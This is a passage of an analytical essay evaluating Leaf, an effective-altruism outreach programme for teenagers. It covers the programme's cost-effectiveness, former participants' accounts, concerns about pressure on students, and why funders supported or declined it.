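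In May 2024 Harris estimated that Leaf produced hours of engagement about as cost-effectively as 80,000 Hours, and connections between people about as cost-effectively as the Centre for Effective Altruism. By Boucher's appeal for 2025, Leaf was tentatively claiming to be cheaper than both. Neither post included the calculation. When a reader of *Leaf's past successes and uncertain future* asked for costs per participant, Boucher gave a few estimates from spring 2024 and offered more data on request.

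The claim about engagement is plausible. 80,000 Hours spent $10.38 million in 2024 and counted 578,733 hours of engagement, or about $18 an hour. A commenter on the forum version of its *80,000 Hours review* calculated the same figure for 2024 and $14.90 for 2022. If each of Leaf's 120 Fellows in early 2024 spent 25 hours on the course and the other 630 people spent the minimum of five, Leaf's cost would be about $6 an hour at the exchange rate in Boucher's appeal. It would be about $13 if only the Fellows' hours count.

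The 80,000 Hours figure covers the whole organisation, whereas Leaf's £30,000 may not include all of its overheads. If overheads doubled that cost, Leaf would cost about $13 an hour counting everyone, or $26 counting only Fellows. Leaf might then be cheaper only if the people who studied alone are counted.

Hours of engagement are also hard to compare. Nearly two-thirds of the 80,000 Hours total in 2024 was podcast listening, while much of its budget paid for career advice, a job board and other services that generate few hours. Its total had more than doubled by mid-2025, mostly because of videos. That would have made each hour much cheaper without showing that 80,000 Hours had become twice as good at changing people's careers. An hour that a 17-year-old spends on a problem sheet may well be worth more than an hour of video, and may be worth less than an hour of advice to someone about to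 change jobs.

CEA defines a connection as someone a person met at an event and now feels comfortable asking for a favour. *Which CEA-funded community-building events are cost-effective?*, an analysis by the head of CEA's community events programme, put the cost of each extra connection at about $152 for regional conferences in late 2022 and $310 for small retreats. Leaf has not published how many connections its students make. At £250 (about $320) each, the 2024 Fellows would have needed to make an average of just over two connections to match the conferences' cost per connection. That seems achievable in a weekly discussion group of about five.

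Online events are a fairer comparison, but their cost per connection is much harder for Leaf to match. CEA's virtual conference cost $50 to $80 per person, and attendees reported an average of 3.7 new connections, or roughly $14 to $22 per connection. A 2024 Fellow would have needed about 15 connections to match even the higher figure. At the 2026 cost of $110, five would be enough, but that cost again excludes Leaf's overheads, whereas CEA's calculations for its in-person events included staff time.

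Connections between teenagers may also be less valuable to the field than connections with people who can offer a job or a grant. The CEA analysis gave 20 points to an attendee who got a job, internship or full-time grant at an EA organisation, and one point to someone who was inspired to take an opportunity or cause more seriously. The three highest-scoring stories from each event made up 20% to 55% of its points. This concentration is partly a result of the scoring scale, as the analysis acknowledges, but Leaf's value may be just as concentrated in a few people.

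If so, the cost per student matters less than how often a course changes someone's career. Suppose a certificate costs $240, including overheads. If one student in 100 enters AI safety or a similar field because of the course, each additional person costs $24,000; at one in 1,000, the cost is $240,000. Leaf's published alumni figures are compatible with either rate.

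## What former participants, funders and critics have said

Two former participants have written long public accounts of how the courses affected them, which counts of alumni in jobs don't measure. One account is largely critical and the other is grateful. Both participants attended residentials, and the grateful participant also took Leaf's online courses.

### A critical account of the 2022 residential

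Laurence Cooke attended the 2022 residential and later wrote about it in *The ‘cult’ that recruited Oxbridge students… including me*, published on 19 October 2024 in Cherwell, an independent student newspaper at Oxford. At the time, Cooke was a student at St John's College and one of the paper's senior editors. Leaf had by then been running only online courses for about a year.

Cooke remembers ten free days at Lady Margaret Hall, with restaurant meals every night, escape rooms and bowling, at a cost of over £2,000 per participant. The students attended sessions on choosing causes and planning careers. They debated whether to help farm animals or prevent the creation of bioweapons, and whether a hostile AI or a permanent high-tech dictatorship was the greater threat. Cooke doubts that everyone came to rank extinction risks above global poverty and climate change, but says "this was exactly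 the direction in which discussion was headed".

That direction was deliberate. In a review of its early programmes, Leaf listed "some engagement with effective altruism and longtermism" among the successes of 2022. Longtermism is the view that improving the distant future is a moral priority, and preventing human extinction is one of its main concerns. Some funders wanted programmes of this kind. When Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has given heavily to effective altruist causes, invited proposals for outreach projects, the first example it gave was a free two-week summer school in Oxford on longtermism. Leaf advertised the 2023 residential as an exploration of aims "like preventing human extinction", so applicants that year could see this focus in advance.

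Cooke also objected that 17-year-olds were assessing, in one-hour sessions, problems that many people never manage to understand. A student who re-ranks the world's problems after an hour may have been convinced by the argument or may have deferred to the older, more confident people presenting it. Leaf's surveys of changed views can't show which happened.

The organisers showed videos that presented Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur and EA donor, as "nothing short of a saint". Bankman-Fried has since received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud. The videos do not seem to have persuaded Cooke and other participants, who thought his strategy of earning as much as possible to give it away was shortsighted. A friend of Cooke's complained that nobody questioned the political systems that had produced the problems under discussion.

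The "cult" in the headline is effective altruism (EA), not Leaf. About a month after he first heard of EA, Cooke went to an EA conference in Berlin, where the people he was sitting with cheerfully agreed that the movement resembled a cult. He thinks people make the comparison partly because EA has its own vocabulary and way of making decisions. He found its methods useful for deciding where charity money should go, but was uneasy about using them to decide what makes a life worthwhile.

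The other alumni quoted in Cherwell, all anonymous, disagree. One left thinking EA was "far too numerical" and lacked human empathy. Another called its core idea noble but thought the organisation had become too preoccupied with recruiting. A third, who is working class, had never experienced Oxbridge-style learning before Leaf and said the course's debates still influenced how they thought about their career.

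Cooke's main worry about his fellow participants was that too many treated Leaf as a stepping stone. He suspected that some were more interested in essay prizes worth thousands of pounds and free trips to European capitals than in the course. Harris's disappointment with long-term engagement after 2022 fits this suspicion, though teenagers lose touch with programmes for many reasons. Cooke also noticed that several participants already knew each other from the same group of ambitious grammar schools. The group was diverse in other respects. According to Leaf, 66% selected an ethnicity other than white and 46% were female. The following year, Leaf offered to pay for pupils' travel, food and accommodation, according to *Leaf Changemakers Fellowship*, a notice from the university outreach partnership Next Steps South West. That may have brought in some who would not otherwise have applied.

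Two years after the residential, Cooke was no longer formally involved in EA. But he had been vegetarian since Leaf because of factory farming, worried more about whether his career would be meaningful, and still wanted it to do some good. He says the movement influenced him "very profoundly", though he also says it is unclear whether any of these changes would have happened without it. He is presumably not among the 40 alumni whom Leaf and Non-Trivial count as having roles at EA and AI safety organisations, a figure that would include someone who took a fellowship only to improve their CV.

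Harris told Cherwell that Leaf often reminded him of young people's "vast potential to help others", and mentioned alumni who were researching how to improve government decision-making or raising money for cost-effective charities. Cooke offers this as evidence that Leaf has directed some alumni towards moral careers, but the students Harris described were still at school, so it was too early to know what careers they would choose.

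### From medicine to biomedical science

A participant in the 2023 residential posted the second account on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The student had spent years preparing to study medicine but accepted a place in biomedical science instead, and gives Leaf much of the credit. Nobody at Leaf saw the post before it appeared.

The student found Leaf while looking for summer schools. Applicants had to give their weirdest opinion and critique their own criticisms of a video. The student then took a five-week online course called "How to save 10 lives by age 20". Leaf's material included the argument that one doctor more or less makes little difference, because patients depend on many professionals, whereas one more researcher could greatly benefit some neglected areas of biology. The student, who still longed to be a doctor, skimmed this at first.

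At the residential, a medical graduate who had moved into vaccine research and then policy gave a talk on pandemics. She took questions from a small group afterwards and spoke to the student individually about their career the next day. After months of emails and further talks, the student used two of their university choices for biomedical science. They also applied for medicine and received offers.

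In January 2024 the student's health, which had been poor for several years, became much worse. They were too ill to study medicine, so they turned down those offers and accepted one for biomedical science. They describe the decision as "heavy hearted but not world ending".

Leaf and the illness both came before the decision, so it is impossible to tell from the story how much each influenced it. Without Leaf, the student would still have had to give up medicine. They might well have ended up in biomedical science too, because UK applicants can normally use only four of their five choices for medicine, and biomedical science is a common fifth.

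It is just as hard to know whether Leaf would have led the student to turn down medicine if they had not been ill. The student had become interested in research but was sorry to give up medicine, and in good health might have accepted one of the offers.

Leaf may have made more difference to how the student felt about the change and to what came after it. By the time medicine became impossible, they had an alternative they wanted, a mentor in biochemistry and contacts who worked on preventing pandemics. A record of degree choices would show only a switch from medicine to research after a Leaf course, and a reader who did not know about the illness would probably give Leaf too much credit.

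Few teenagers have such a dramatic reason to change their plans, but exam results, money and family all affect what they study. Unlike one person's story, a comparison across many applicants could average out these influences.

### Pressure on teenagers

In Leaf's review, Harris cited anecdotal evidence from 2022 that some of the concerns about outreach to high-school students were justified "to some extent". His only example was "some evidence of overwhelmingness". He did not say how many participants seemed overwhelmed, how badly, or what Leaf did about it.

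*The Road You Might Want To Take*, an EA Forum post by Arjun, describes how this kind of pressure can arise unintentionally. Arjun names Leaf and Non-Trivial as the most prominent programmes for teenagers, but does not claim to have attended either. He discovered EA when he was struggling with what his life would be like after school. Joining a community of people doing something important seemed like a "no-brainer", and EA quickly became part of his identity.

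Arjun now wishes people had discussed his worldview in more descriptive and less prescriptive terms, which he thinks might have been better for his mental health. He suspects that discussions of AI safety contributed more to the problem than general EA ideas did. If he is right, Leaf has the most reason to be careful with its course on the dangers of AI.

He also worries about a celebrity culture in which some people seem important because of who they know, and newcomers struggle to judge who deserves their attention. Leaf's videos of Bankman-Fried are a good example of this danger, though Cooke's group was sceptical. Arjun says he is "quite uncertain" about his argument, which relies mainly on his own experience.

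Boucher replied to *The Road You Might Want To Take* that the people running Leaf and Non-Trivial were "definitely thinking about these topics". He invited Arjun to discuss what they were already doing and what more they could do. The reply was friendly but described no specific safeguards.

The 2023 participant felt much less pressure. They felt unworthy beside the other students at first, but wrote that staff welcomed polite disagreement and told students to discard ideas they did not find useful. The participant uses EA's methods without calling themselves an EA. They also learned that people can set aside part of their money for the most effective charities and spend the rest, without guilt, on causes they simply care about. Cooke had understood EA to mean almost the opposite: "Dedicate all your efforts to tackling the biggest problems, leave everything else behind." Leaf may have changed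 its teaching between 2022 and 2023, or the two students may have taken different lessons from similar material.

Guilt is a known problem among adults in the movement. *May-August 2021*, a report on the EA Infrastructure Fund's grants (Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2021), explains why the fund paid for free and discounted therapy for community members. Several people had found it especially useful to see a therapist who understood EA, for example because they felt guilty about doing less good than others. The report also covers the fund's first grants for the programme that became Leaf.

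Leaf has people responsible for students' welfare. In 2023, it advertised for a safeguarding lead to keep participants "safe, happy, and healthy", and gave facilitators some safeguarding duties too. The lead was also meant to help participants work on important problems in the long term. These aims could conflict if an overwhelmed student needed a long break from thinking about such problems.

In his funding appeal on Manifund, a website where projects seek donations, Boucher named three people on the team, including a safeguarding lead. The last of his ten highlights from the 2024 online courses was "No major disasters!" That is reassuring about serious incidents, but a student could become anxious or lose sleep without anyone calling it a disaster. Staff may also find it harder to notice a struggling student on a weekly video call than at a residential, though an online student has family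 and friends nearby.

Non-Trivial and Leaf later reported an "excellent safety record" for Non-Trivial's early 2026 research programme. They said no one had used its feedback or anonymous forms to report harm from the content, the ideology or other people. Their announcement contains no such statement about Leaf's courses, which have different students and content.

### Why funders said yes or no

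In 2021, the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF) gave Holness-Tofts $37,800 for six months' salary and, two months later, $41,257 to increase the size and quality of the October course, which the fund described as a course on longtermism. Together the grants come to nearly $5,000 for each of the pilot's 16 places, although some of the salary may have paid for other outreach. Cooke's figure of over £2,000 per participant for the next year is therefore plausible.

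Buck Shlegeris, the fund manager who assessed both applications, was "generally excited about high school outreach" and thought Holness-Tofts a particularly good candidate for it. Daniel and colleagues add that Holness-Tofts had co-written the curriculum for a successful introductory EA course, and that the fund wanted "careful experiments" with younger audiences. The fund made both decisions before the pilot took place, so its reasons for expecting the project to go well cannot be evidence that it did.

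The fund was also not especially selective in that round. It approved 71% of applications, not counting those it had screened out early or that applicants had withdrawn. Its managers said the rate seemed high at first glance, but after a review they tentatively concluded that their decisions had been broadly correct.

The EAIF's reasons for its early 2023 grant, which supported Leaf for the next two years, would be more informative, because by then the fund could look back on two residentials. But it does not appear to have published those reasons. Daniel, Hutchinson and colleagues (2022) had already announced in *September-December 2021* that it would probably be the fund's last report in the usual format.

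In May 2024 Harris thought that the EAIF would probably renew its support. By the time Leaf appealed for money for 2025, Boucher had approached several funders but secured no new funding. One, which he did not name, had explicitly rejected Leaf without giving feedback. He warned that he might have to look for another job.

A Manifund employee had earlier suggested, in a comment on Leaf's review, that Harris try the site. Boucher's appeal there raised nothing and drew no comments, so it is hard to tell what donors thought of Leaf. Some may have read the appeal and decided against giving, while others may never have seen it or may have had no money left. Both this result and Leaf's earlier success with the EAIF depended partly on who was giving money away at the time.

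Carina Initiatives, a philanthropic organisation focused on mathematical talent, then gave Leaf more secure funding. Leaf first announced funding to run programmes through summer 2026. By September 2026, Non-Trivial and Leaf were calling Carina a "multi-year anchor funder" and planning to reach 1,600 students in their main programmes over the next year. They did not give the amount or Carina's reasons.

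Carina made a longer commitment after already paying for some courses, which suggests that it was satisfied with what it had seen. That is a better sign than a first grant to an untested project. But given its aims, Carina could be very happy with Leaf even if no student ever worked on AI safety.

### Requests for more evidence

A reader of Leaf's appeal for 2025 asked Boucher for costs per participant, early signs of impact and the amount Leaf had received from the EAIF, and found his reply helpful. Leaf has published much more since then, but it still shares many of its data and planning documents only on request.

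Sharing documents only on request is reasonable when they contain information about teenagers. But a funder who reads them privately cannot easily explain a decision to others, and outsiders cannot check whether the funder interpreted them well.

No independent evaluation of Leaf appears to have been published. The closest is Harris and Noetel's 2023 comparison with rejected applicants. Harris was running the programme at the time, and Noetel had led a research project that the EAIF funded in the same 2021 round as Leaf's pilot. These connections do not seem to have made them lenient, since Harris found the results disappointing. An independent evaluator could start with the full data from that comparison, then contact both groups of applicants again to find out what they are doing now.
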